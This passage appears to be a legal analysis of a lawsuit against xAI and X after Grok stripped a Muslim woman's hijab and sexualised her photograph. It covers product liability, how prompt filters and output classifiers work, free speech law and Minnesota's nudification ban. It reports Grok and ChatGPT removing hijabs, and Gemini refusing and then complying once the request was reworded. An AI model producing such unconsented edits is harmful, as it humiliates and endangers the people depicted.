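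Strict liability applies even if the maker was careful, but it covers only products, so xAI has good reason to call Grok a service. Character Technologies made a similar argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about a teenager who killed himself after becoming dependent on the company's chatbot app. The company relied on the prevailing view that software is not a product (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In May 2025 the federal judge let the product claims go ahead, treating the app as a product so far as the claims came from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

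Al-Khatahtbeh's claims could fall on either side of that line. Missing filters and automatic posting sound like defects in an app, but the harm came from a picture, which is a form of expression. Her best answer is that the harm in *Garcia* also came through a chatbot's output. The judge in that case allowed the claims because the alleged flaws, such as not checking users' ages, were in how the company had built the app.

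*Garcia* doesn't bind a court in California. The ruling also came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, so no appeals court will review the judge's reasoning.

xAI can point to an older decision that carries more weight in California. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom guide became so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges did suggest that software might be one if it failed to produce the result for which someone had designed it. But Grok gave its users what they asked for, so that suggestion doesn't help Al-Khatahtbeh much. She would do better to say that she is complaining about the machine that made the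 picture, not about an idea in it.

Recent California rulings differ on how product liability applies to social media. The judge in the federal litigation over social media addiction, which is in the district where Al-Khatahtbeh filed, considered a platform's features one by one instead of deciding whether the whole platform was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot. In the state case *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, but the court was unwilling to extend product liability to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

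A federal judge applying California law has to predict what the state's highest court would decide. The feature-by-feature approach gives Al-Khatahtbeh a reasonable chance, because she can name specific features she says were missing. If she loses on this point, her negligence claims survive, since a company can also be careless in providing a service.

### The safeguards she calls standard

Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that xAI left out safeguards that other companies routinely use. The three Tennessee teenagers suing xAI make a similar allegation, and their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) explains how most of these safeguards work.

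The earliest safeguard is to remove sexual images from the training data, which makes the model less likely to produce them. xAI announced in 2024 that it had trained Aurora on "billions of examples from the internet", and Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that it didn't filter out the sexual content. Such filtering would probably reduce nudity, but it would do much less to prevent images of people in bikinis, which appear in ordinary holiday photographs. It would do nothing to stop the model from showing a woman's hair, because a model trained without any images of women's hair would be useless.

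Before release, a company can also hire outsiders to try to make its model produce forbidden pictures, then fix the weaknesses they find. This is called red-teaming. But testers mostly look for the harms on their list. If nobody at xAI had thought of unveiling as a harm, a red team could have spent weeks testing for nudity without asking Grok to remove a hijab.

Once the model is in use, a prompt filter checks each request and rejects those that appear to be for forbidden material. This takes little computing power because the filter runs before the model generates anything. A simple filter looks for certain words, so it can miss a harmful request in unfamiliar language and block a harmless one that contains a listed word. xAI could also restrict Grok through its standing instructions, but if Jess Asato's lawyers are right about what the instructions contained, they made refusals less likely.

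An output classifier checks the finished picture before anyone sees it, estimates how likely it is to break a rule, and blocks it if that likelihood is too high. This is the most useful safeguard against sexual images because it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. It would have been especially valuable for Grok's account on X, where the user couldn't see a picture before the public did.

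The last safeguard is removing a picture within 48 hours of a report. This can't prevent the first few thousand views, but it limits how long the picture stays up. It is the safeguard most relevant to what Al-Khatahtbeh says happened after 2 January.

All this was less clearly "standard" than either complaint suggests. The *Class Action Complaint* cites bodies such as Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the standards it describes are mainly meant to prevent sexual images of children. The teenagers' lawyers argue that these standards have to cover adults too, because a model that can sexualise adults can't be stopped from sexualising children. That may be true, but it doesn't show that other companies were protecting adults from bikini edits. NPR (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in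 ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. So although companies normally had filters, they may not normally have set them strictly enough to protect Al-Khatahtbeh.

### Why a nudity check passes uncovered hair

Suppose an output classifier checks a picture of Al-Khatahtbeh in her fur coat with her hair showing. It would give the picture a nudity score close to zero, and that score would be correct, because the picture shows a clothed woman outdoors in winter. Making the classifier stricter wouldn't help, because one strict enough to reject this picture would also have to reject nearly every picture of a woman without a headscarf.

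What is wrong with the picture can be seen only by comparing it with the original. A safeguard against unveiling would therefore need three steps:

1. Check whether the person in the original photograph is wearing a head covering.
2. Check whether the user is asking for an edit that would remove it.
3. Check whether the same person still has the covering in the finished picture.

Checking the request alone isn't enough, because a tool can remove a hijab that the user never mentioned. The paid headshot tools in the Berkeley researcher's test did this to women who only wanted a better portrait. The final check would catch such cases. Current image models can recognise a headscarf without much difficulty, so it is more likely that nobody had thought to include this check than that it was technically too hard.

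Most of such a check's refusals could be wrong even if it were fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that Grok makes 20,000 pictures in an hour and 100 of them remove a religious head covering. A check that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 95 harmful pictures and 199 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the refusals would be mistakes, but 99% of the harmless edits would still go through, and a user wrongly prevented from removing, for example, a woolly hat from a photograph would lose very little.

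### Four chatbots in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a test of whether mainstream chatbots would remove a hijab. The reporter, Johana Bhuiyan, used an AI-generated picture of a woman, so the test exposed nobody real. Bot Mutiny and Young (2026), in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*, give matching accounts of the results:

| Chatbot | Hijab | Dress | Sikh turban | Nun's habit |
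|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Removed | Refused | Removed | Removed |
| Grok (xAI) | Removed | Refused | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini (Google) | Refused, then removed after a reworded request | Not reported | Refused, then removed after a reworded request | Removed |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Has no image editing, but said it would refuse | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

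ChatGPT treated the hijab as headwear that it could change, but refused to take off the dress because doing so "would expose the person's body". Grok called the hijab edit "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". After refusing to remove the dress, it offered a "less explicit version" that might have left the woman in underwear. SmarterArticles concludes that these systems decide what to refuse based on exposed skin, which is consistent with how a nudity classifier would work.

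Gemini's first answer was closer to what Al-Khatahtbeh wants. It responded that it could not remove clothing or head coverings from pictures of real people without their consent, and that any such edit would have to guess at what was underneath. When Bhuiyan reworded the request, Gemini made the edit, and it removed the nun's habit too. Google had evidently designed Gemini to refuse some of these requests, but the refusal seems to have depended on how the request was worded rather than on what the edit would do to the picture.

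Claude said it would not remove a real woman's hijab whatever the user's reason, because the edit was tied to "their religious dress and identity" and someone could use it to harass or misrepresent her. Claude can't edit pictures, so its refusal could not be tested. ChatGPT removed the hijab, then conceded when pressed that exposing a woman's hair can violate her privacy or religious practice. All four companies declined to comment.

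The Guardian used a handful of pictures and reported no repeated trials, so the results don't show how often each chatbot refuses. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of why it behaved that way. The tests came nine months after the edits of Al-Khatahtbeh's photograph, and the companies may have changed their systems several times in between.

Even so, both sides could use these results. Gemini's first refusal is evidence that a company can train a chatbot to recognise the problem, and the refusals over the dress show that Grok could already distinguish between edits. xAI's lawyers would reply that OpenAI's product did the same thing as Grok, and that Google's did so after further prompting. It is hard to say that xAI fell below an industry standard in January by letting Grok remove hijabs if the industry's best-known chatbots were still doing it in October.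 Eviane Leidig, of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, told the Guardian that unveiling Muslim women may not clearly break platforms' rules "but it's still harmful". That gap between the harm and the rules is one reason why Al-Khatahtbeh can't rely on industry practice for those pictures.

### Consumer expectations, and risk against benefit

A plaintiff in California can prove a design defect under either of two tests. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an accident with a construction vehicle.

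Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The people who used Grok on Al-Khatahtbeh's photograph got what they wanted, so xAI could argue that Grok met their expectations. Two Democratic attorneys general allege that Musk's companies built "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If they are right, a user who knew of that mode would hardly have been surprised by sexual pictures.

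Al-Khatahtbeh would say the relevant expectations are about safety, and that ordinary people on X didn't expect an undressed version of their selfie to appear under their own post. That seems true of most people. But the California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer expectations test is only for cases where jurors can judge the danger from everyday experience. xAI had added the editing feature to X only in December, so people had at most a few weeks to form expectations about it.

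The risk-benefit test is better for Al-Khatahtbeh. She first has to show that the design caused her injury. The companies then have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury would consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Baldocchi discusses a similar product claim that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, brought against xAI in New York in January 2026. St. Clair has to prove that the design was not reasonably safe, so California's rule is noticeably more favorable to plaintiffs.

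Grok's output in January makes the likelihood of harm easy to show for sexualised pictures. The seriousness of that harm is more open to dispute, because most product cases involve serious physical injury. Editing strangers' photographs has modest benefits, such as making jokes and fixing bad lighting, and very few of these uses depend on being able to undress someone.

X knows which account posted each photograph, so without any better classifiers it could have let Grok's account edit a picture only at the request of the person who posted it. Strangers replying to Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie then couldn't have had Grok alter it, and no software would have needed to recognise a hijab. The restriction would also have blocked many harmless jokes, and a determined stranger could still have copied her photograph and posted it himself. But it would have cost little and left Grok a fully working chatbot.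 Her lawyers don't appear to have proposed it, though it may be their strongest alternative design.

Federal courts don't accept later repairs as proof of a defect. But if the companies deny that a safer design was feasible, her lawyers could use X's January restrictions to show that it was.

The fact that competitors did the same wouldn't settle the matter under this test. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver complained that Toyota had not made electronic stability control standard on a pickup truck. The California Supreme Court allowed evidence that no other maker had done so, because it could help a jury weigh the design's risks and benefits, but said that following custom is not a defence in itself. Toyota still won the case, so jurors may well give industry custom some weight.

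xAI might also blame misuse, as it did when it sued Terry Harwood for allegedly getting around Grok's safeguards. Misuse excuses a maker in California only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. By January 2026 people had been using Grok to undress women for at least seven months, and the strangers under Al-Khatahtbeh's post apparently just asked.

### Who should have had a warning

A maker can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or could have known about when it sold the product. Warning users would have been useless here, because the strangers asked Grok to alter Al-Khatahtbeh's picture precisely because they knew what it would do.

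A warning to people who posted photographs would have made more sense. When X opened the feature to everyone, it could have told its users that any stranger could now edit their public pictures and that the results would appear underneath. Al-Khatahtbeh never used Grok, but she did use X, so X Corp. could easily have reached her. She would still have to show that the warning would have changed what she did. She might say she would have posted the selfie only to approved followers, or not at all. That is believable, though less so for someone whose work depends on being seen, and the companies would probably ask why she kept her account public until the police advised otherwise.

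Even a good warning might not have been enough. People would still have had to accept the risk or stop posting pictures of themselves, and a company can't normally make up for a dangerous design by warning bystanders to avoid it.

### Negligence and the handling of her reports

Her negligence claims have strong evidence that xAI should have foreseen sexualised edits, including the Consumer Federation of America's letter of August 2025. Some evidence also concerned Muslim women in particular. In September 2025, Leidig's centre published a study of 1,326 posts containing AI-generated images in India. According to Young, sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. The study wasn't about Grok, and her lawyers would need to show that someone at xAI had read it or should have. But the study makes it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted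 what happened to a prominent Muslim woman just over three months later.

Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owners liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios, since a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Al-Khatahtbeh needs this argument more for the removal of her hijab than for the lingerie.

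Negligent undertaking is a narrower claim, because someone who performs a protective task carelessly is generally liable only if the carelessness increases the danger or people rely on the task being done. If X hid the pictures from Al-Khatahtbeh alone, she may have believed they were gone and stopped looking for other help. That reliance would have left her worse off than if X had told her it was doing nothing. But she went to the police within a day or so of reporting the pictures, which suggests she didn't rely on X for long.

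St. Clair's case may raise the issue more clearly. She alleges that Grok promised to stop making sexualised images of her and then made many more. The promise is unusual because no employee made it, but the company chose to let its software answer such complaints.

California courts usually follow a version of this rule that refers to *physical* harm, and Al-Khatahtbeh has suffered none, as far as the public accounts show. Section 230 is also a problem for this claim, given how the Ninth Circuit treated a similar one in *Barnes v. Yahoo*.

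### Someone who never used Grok and has no physical injury

Al-Khatahtbeh probably doesn't need to have used Grok to sue over its design. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective part swerved into another vehicle, and the California Supreme Court let the people in the other vehicle sue the maker. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers because, unlike buyers, they can't inspect the product or choose another one. That reasoning fits Al-Khatahtbeh well, since her lack of an xAI account makes her more like the people in the other vehicle. KQED reported that one of the four plaintiffs in the San José class action isn't alleged to use even X, so the same question could come up there.

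The lack of physical injury is a much bigger obstacle. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about people who had drunk water polluted by a tyre factory's waste, the California Supreme Court said that there is no general duty to avoid causing emotional distress through carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant broke some other duty, and with rare exceptions the breach must have threatened physical injury. *Garcia* does not help Al-Khatahtbeh on this point, because that case involved a boy's death.

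Al-Khatahtbeh has no certain way around *Potter*. She could argue that the pictures did threaten her physically, since a racial slur on a Muslim woman's face may encourage someone to attack her, but a court might find that too speculative without evidence of actual threats. She could also rely on section 1708.86 as the other duty, but that works only for sexually explicit pictures.

She could instead argue that the companies took on a duty to protect her from emotional distress. *Potter* allows for this argument. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and told her to have her husband tested. Their marriage broke down, and the court let the husband sue for his distress although he had no physical injury. A system for reporting intimate or abusive pictures exists largely to spare people distress, so X arguably took on that duty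 when it accepted her report. This is probably her best argument for damages for a picture that removed only the hijab, but it would cover only the harm done after she reported the picture, not the shock of finding it.

A strict liability claim faces much the same difficulty. California courts developed strict liability for physical injury and property damage, and they have been reluctant to award damages under it for distress alone. Her lawyers would be asking the judge to extend the law in two ways, by treating Grok as a product and by treating distress as an injury that product liability covers.

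Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct but not physical harm. It was the only claim the judge dismissed in *Garcia*, because the mother hadn't properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Releasing a dangerous product may be careless or greedy without being legally outrageous.

Al-Khatahtbeh has somewhat stronger facts. The women in the January class action allege that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit from an appetite for "humiliating non-consensual sexual images", as Bloomberg Government quotes their complaint, and she could say the same. But California also requires that the defendant aimed its conduct at the plaintiff or acted in her presence, knowing she was there. Nobody at xAI had Al-Khatahtbeh in mind on New Year's Day. The companies learned of her only from her report,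 so this claim too may depend on what X did after receiving it. A jury could well find it outrageous if someone reviewed the pictures and decided to leave them up where she couldn't see them, but probably not if an automatic system hid them from her while her report waited in a queue.

### The order she is asking for

Money would do little to remove pictures that are still online or to prevent further prompts. Al-Khatahtbeh also wants a permanent injunction with five main terms, which Bot Mutiny summarises from the complaint.

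The companies would first have to delete all sexually explicit pictures of her that they control and stop disclosing them. This is the easiest term to justify, because it concerns specific pictures of the person who is suing. It would miss copies on other websites. It would also miss the pictures in which Grok removed only her hijab, if a court reads "sexually explicit" as section 1708.86 defines it. Those pictures drew most of the news coverage, and X could then lawfully leave them up even after she won. Her lawyers could cover them by asking for deletion of all the altered pictures she has identified, but the judge would need a legal basis other than section 1708.86 for the clothed ones.

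She also wants the companies to maintain prompt filters and output classifiers. Federal courts must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, and this term, at least as summarised, is vague. A company could comply with a filter that hardly works, and xAI already had some filters in January. A more useful order would set a result, for example that Grok must refuse at least 99% of a fixed set of test requests chosen by an independent expert. A nudity classifier passes uncovered hair, so even an excellent one would not catch unveiling unless the order required a comparison with the original picture.

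The most ambitious term would require Grok to refuse prompts to remove clothing from "an identifiable real person". A headscarf is clothing in the ordinary sense, so the rule should cover hijabs. But ChatGPT treated a head covering as something different from a dress, and a company that wanted to read the order narrowly could do the same, so the order should name religious head coverings.

As drafted, the rule would block many harmless edits, such as a man removing his own jacket for a passport-style portrait or a family removing a paper hat from a Christmas photograph. An exception for users' own pictures would mean taking the user's word or checking their identity, and checking would require collecting facial data. An exception for outerwear would be easier to apply. It would need a limit, because someone may be wearing nothing under a coat, but the output classifier could enforce one.

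The rule would also miss some harmful edits, because it depends on what the prompt asks for. It doesn't cover a hijab that disappears during some other edit, or a slur added to someone's face. It also wouldn't clearly cover a picture that Grok generates from a person's name rather than a photograph. A rule about results would work better. It would bar Grok from producing a realistic picture of a real person wearing less than in the original, or without a religious head covering worn in the original. Software can't always tell whether a person is real, as the Guardian's test picture shows, so Grok would have to treat every realistic face as a real one.

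The biggest difficulty with this term could be that Al-Khatahtbeh is suing alone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about government policy, the Supreme Court said that federal courts should not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief, so the companies could ask for an order that protects only her. Grok would then have to recognise her face in any photograph, which would require xAI to keep a digital template of it, and she may not want that. Her lawyers could argue that a general rule is simpler and less intrusive, and that the benefit to everyone else is a side effect. That is a decent argument, but a class action would be a more natural way to get such an order. Free speech law may limit the rule further.

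Under the removal term, the companies would have 72 hours from written notice to take down reported material. If this had applied in January, the deadline would have been about 5 January. Al-Khatahtbeh says some pictures were still public on 20 March, 77 days after she reported them. The order should require removal for everyone, because otherwise X could comply by hiding a post only from the person who complained. It also needs some check on false reports, because people could use them to get genuine news photographs deleted. A post on X usually gets most of its views in the first three days, and the order can't undo those.

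Finally, the companies would have to certify to the court that they had complied. They could face penalties for a false certificate, which gives the other terms some force. But xAI would be assessing its own compliance, and a single certificate would soon be out of date because companies change their models every few months. The judge would learn much more from regular tests by someone outside the company, with the results filed in court. Those tests would need to include photographs of women in hijabs, or Grok could pass them all and still remove a woman's headscarf, as it did with Al-Khatahtbeh's.

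## Whether free speech law protects the edits

An order barring Grok from making certain pictures would restrict speech, because American courts treat pictures as speech in much the same way as words. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, but not private companies, from "abridging the freedom of speech", so xAI could choose to stop Grok from removing hijabs without raising a constitutional question. The amendment binds judges even in lawsuits between private parties. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), reasoning that a large award of damages can silence a speaker as effectively as a criminal law. The companies can therefore raise a free speech defense against both the damages Al-Khatahtbeh wants and the injunction.

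### When a court may restrict a picture

A few kinds of speech have little or no protection, including obscenity, sexual images of children, true threats and defamation. Nonconsensual nudes of adults aren't a separate category. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) recounts that the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to make them one in 2020 because the US Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to create new categories.

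A government can still restrict other speech. If it does so because of what the speech conveys, it normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means showing that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Laws that aren't aimed at content face an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. They must serve an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on nude pictures or on unveiled ones would be based on what the pictures show, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to either.

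Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but Minnesota won *State v. Casillas* in 2020. The case concerned a 2016 state law against sharing real intimate images of people without their consent. The court upheld the law because it was narrow. It applied only to people who intentionally shared an image and knew, or should have known, that the subject had not consented, and it had exemptions, including one for matters of public interest.

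California's section 1708.86 has most of the same limits, so Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim looks fairly safe from a free speech defence if any of the pictures counts as sexually explicit. The defence is also harder for xAI to argue because the company, as quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General, accepts that a state has "a legitimate interest in prohibiting the dissemination of artificially generated nude images" of real people without their consent.

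Free speech is a bigger problem for her other claims, which have no such limits written into them. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a famous preacher could not recover damages for distress caused by a crude parody advertisement, because nobody would have taken it as fact. Al-Khatahtbeh, a former candidate for Congress, might well count as a public figure too, and the companies could then point out that people in the thread knew the pictures were fake.

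She could answer that *Falwell* protects satire, and that a picture of her in lingerie with a slur on her forehead does not satirise anything. Courts also give less protection to speech on purely private matters. Her answer is weaker for a picture that removed only the hijab, because the hijab is a subject of political debate and she had posted her selfie from a political event.

### Whose speech is at stake

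Three parties could claim some free speech right to the picture: the stranger who asked for it, the company whose software made and posted it, and the people who saw it. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor interviewed in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), expects courts to take years to settle whose rights count. He guesses they will end up considering all three.

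In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI describes Grok's output as "images and videos that users create", which weakens any claim that the pictures are xAI's own speech. Minnesota's lawyers reply that xAI merely supplies a tool. They add that the company can't rely on its users' rights either, because its own rules forbid users to undress real people.

According to Olds (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok sues Minnesota for right to keep ‘nudifying’ images*, when someone asks Grok for an edit, xAI's servers receive the request and its processors make the picture, while the user contributes no skill. But making the picture doesn't by itself make xAI a speaker. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

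Minnesota's argument about tools would probably be weaker in Al-Khatahtbeh's case, because Grok's account published the pictures. In *Sullivan*, the First Amendment protected the New York Times for publishing the disputed statements even though they came from an advertisement that civil rights supporters had placed. xAI could therefore argue, without contradicting itself, that strangers made the pictures and that it has a right to publish what others make. That argument would be harder to make about its private app, which shows a picture only to the person who asked for it.

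The First Amendment also protects a right to receive information, so viewers' interests matter. That right adds little to the defence of a picture made to humiliate one woman, but more if the picture makes a point about a politician, since voters have an interest in seeing it.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

xAI has set out its free speech arguments most fully in its challenge to Minnesota's ban. The state House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The governor signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

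Most laws on intimate images apply to whoever shares the picture, but Minnesota's applies to websites, software developers and others who let people use a tool that "nudifies". A tool nudifies if it produces a picture of an identifiable person with an intimate part that the original didn't show, and the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person shown.

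Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes the Minnesota law's definition of an intimate part, which includes the groin, inner thigh and buttocks as well as the genitals and breasts, so it would cover many bikini pictures that section 1708.86 leaves out. The civil penalty is up to $500,000 for each "access, download, or use", and victims can also sue for damages.

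The differences from the law upheld in *Casillas* and from section 1708.86 explain much of the criticism:

| | Minnesota's 2016 law | California's section 1708.86 | Minnesota's 2026 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Sharing a real intimate image | Disclosing a realistic fake | Providing a tool that makes realistic fakes |
| Does consent matter? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must the defendant have known, or had reason to know, that consent was missing? | Yes | Yes | No |
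| Exemption for matters of public interest? | Yes | Yes | No |

xAI argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which it says the ban fails. Minnesota answers that the ban regulates what a tool can do, as a law against lock picks would, and needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny. This seems doubtful, since nobody can tell whether a tool breaks the law without looking at what its pictures show.

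xAI's first specific objection is that the ban covers pictures with no nudity in the ordinary sense, such as people in swimwear and shirtless men. Minnesota replies that the ban protects a person's choice about what to show. A competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo has made that choice, but someone who was photographed fully clothed and then put in a Speedo by software has not. This explains well why the picture may harm someone, but not why the same rule should apply when the person agreed to the edit.

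xAI also says the ban would catch satire. One of its examples is an AI picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. Minnesota's lawyers respond that the realism requirement exempts parody entirely. But the requirement concerns whether the body looks like the person's own, and a picture can look realistic in that way and still be an obvious joke. The lawyers also write that someone could legally make a satirical picture of a shirtless politician by hand, in Photoshop, which suggests that the AI version could be illegal after all.

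The ban's weakest point is that it applies even when the person depicted consents. Techdirt thinks people should shun nudification apps but still calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Its *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the law could cover someone editing a picture of themselves. Minnesota's lawyers say an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one. That may be true, but the state could target nonconsensual abuse by making lack of consent part of the rule, as it did in its 2023 law on election deepfakes. That law, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), applies only if the person depicted hasn't consented.

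xAI objects, too, that a company can be liable even if it bans such pictures and tries hard to prevent them. Kosseff thinks this is one of the company's better arguments, because the fear of huge penalties could discourage lawful uses. Minnesota's lawyers answer that a company whose product generates so much illegal material can't disclaim its predictable results.

Finally, xAI says that existing laws, including the Take It Down Act, restrict less speech. Minnesota replies that those laws help only after someone has made the picture. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a tool that posts automatically, because strangers see the picture before the victim can report it.

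The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill in February but turned against the law after xAI sued. The group accepts that nonconsensual images can hurt people and that victims should have remedies "not unlike" those for defamation, but says the final law didn't strike the right balance. This position is compatible with much of Al-Khatahtbeh's first claim, in which she is suing over particular published pictures that she didn't consent to.

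### Two refusals and a one-sentence order

xAI sued on 27 July 2026 and asked two days later for an emergency order to keep the law from taking effect. On 31 July, Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused. Donovan Frank, the federal judge in the case, noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had come to court only three days before it took effect. This suggested to him that the harm wasn't immediate. He agreed to hear a request for a preliminary injunction instead, which would block enforcement while the lawsuit continued.

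The US Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the hearing. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* says the statement supports the challenge, though the department took no position on the injunction. The department argued that the ban went further than federal law, and Gizmodo reports that it warned that a patchwork of state AI rules could hamper the industry. Those arguments are more about national AI policy than free speech. They may matter less to Al-Khatahtbeh's case because section 1708.86 is much closer to the federal law.

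Frank refused the injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later court ruling couldn't repair, and because its delay again counted against it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) also quotes Frank's finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

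Frank did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment. He called the constitutional questions "complex" and said he would take them up soon, because Minnesota had asked him to dismiss the case. The ruling is therefore weak support for the claim that such laws are constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. It also asked Frank to suspend the law during the appeal, and he refused that too, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

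The company then appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. It disputed that it had delayed and said its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people. On 2 October the court granted an injunction that stops Minnesota from enforcing the ban during the appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The ban was still on hold in the latest reports, from October.

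Judges normally consider who is likely to win before granting an order like this, so these judges may see merit in xAI's arguments, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February the same court refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, whereas xAI had waited less than three months. Because the judges gave no reasons, the order is weak evidence of their views on the constitutional question, and it has no direct effect in California.

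xAI is also attacking the whole ban before Minnesota has enforced it against anyone, so it has to show that the ban's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Al-Khatahtbeh's judge will have particular pictures to consider. The companies can't defend a fake nude of her by pointing out that some other rule might block a joke about a governor.

### Satire, caution and the monitoring of prompts

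Reclaim the Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship and surveillance, argues that liability for such edits would change what everyone can do with AI, because companies would ban edits of real people altogether, block satire and monitor what users type. A company has good reason to refuse whenever it is unsure, since it gains almost nothing from any one picture but could lose a lawsuit over it.

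xAI's own filings support the prediction about edits. It told Frank that the penalties left it "no practical choice but to restrict" its image-editing features. Two days after the ban took effect, Techdirt could find no announcement of any changes, although eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* later reported that the law had already affected the product. The warning was also in xAI's interest, since it was asking a judge to block the law.

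The usual reply is that the law has restricted private wrongs for centuries without ending public debate. People can sue over libel and, in many states, over the commercial use of their faces, yet newspapers and comedians continue to work. On this view, requiring a company to get consent before it publishes a sexualised picture of a stranger restricts very little speech worth protecting.

Consent can't be the whole test, though, because politicians rarely consent to satire, and requiring their permission would let them block it. Section 1708.86 deals with this through exceptions for political works and commentary. A judge can apply those exceptions by looking at the caption and context, but software that has only a second or two may refuse everything without applying them. Reclaim the Net's objection is therefore stronger against an automatic filter than against damages for a particular picture.

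The concern about monitoring is reasonable, but xAI already does a lot of it, as its suit against Terry Harwood shows. Liability could lead the company to keep more records of ordinary people's requests, which would harm their privacy. But checking a prompt doesn't require keeping it or knowing who wrote it.

### Applying this to the hijab

Minnesota's ban wouldn't cover an edit that removes only a hijab, because hair is not an intimate part. But the state's argument about the swimmer applies well to unveiling. Its lawyers describe the harm as showing something that people "did not themselves choose to present to the world", and a woman who covers her hair has made the same kind of choice as someone who keeps a coat on.

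A court might still hesitate to call the interest compelling. Legislators have collected years of evidence about fake nudes, and American courts have upheld several laws against sharing real ones. There is much less evidence about unveiling, and no American intimate-image law is known to have been tested on it.

In *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned New York's ban on a film that officials considered sacrilegious, because a state has no legitimate interest in protecting religions from views they dislike. A ban on showing Muslim women without their hijabs would have the same flaw, because it would enforce one view of how Muslim women should look, which many of them don't share.

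A rule about consent could avoid this. It might bar anyone from publishing a realistic picture that changes an identifiable person's religious dress without her agreement. It would have to cover adding a headscarf as well as removing one. Otherwise people could edit a stranger's photograph to illustrate the opinion that women should cover, but not the opinion that they should uncover. Courts are especially hostile to rules that favour one side of an argument. The rule should also cover turbans and nuns' habits, and it would need an exception for commentary on public affairs.

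Suppose a man edits the hijab out of a holiday photograph of a woman who is not a public figure, then posts it under her name to upset her. The rule would apply, and the free speech objection is weak because the picture concerns only her and he can still criticise the hijab as harshly as he likes. A judge would need to decide only whether she wore the hijab and whether she agreed to its removal.

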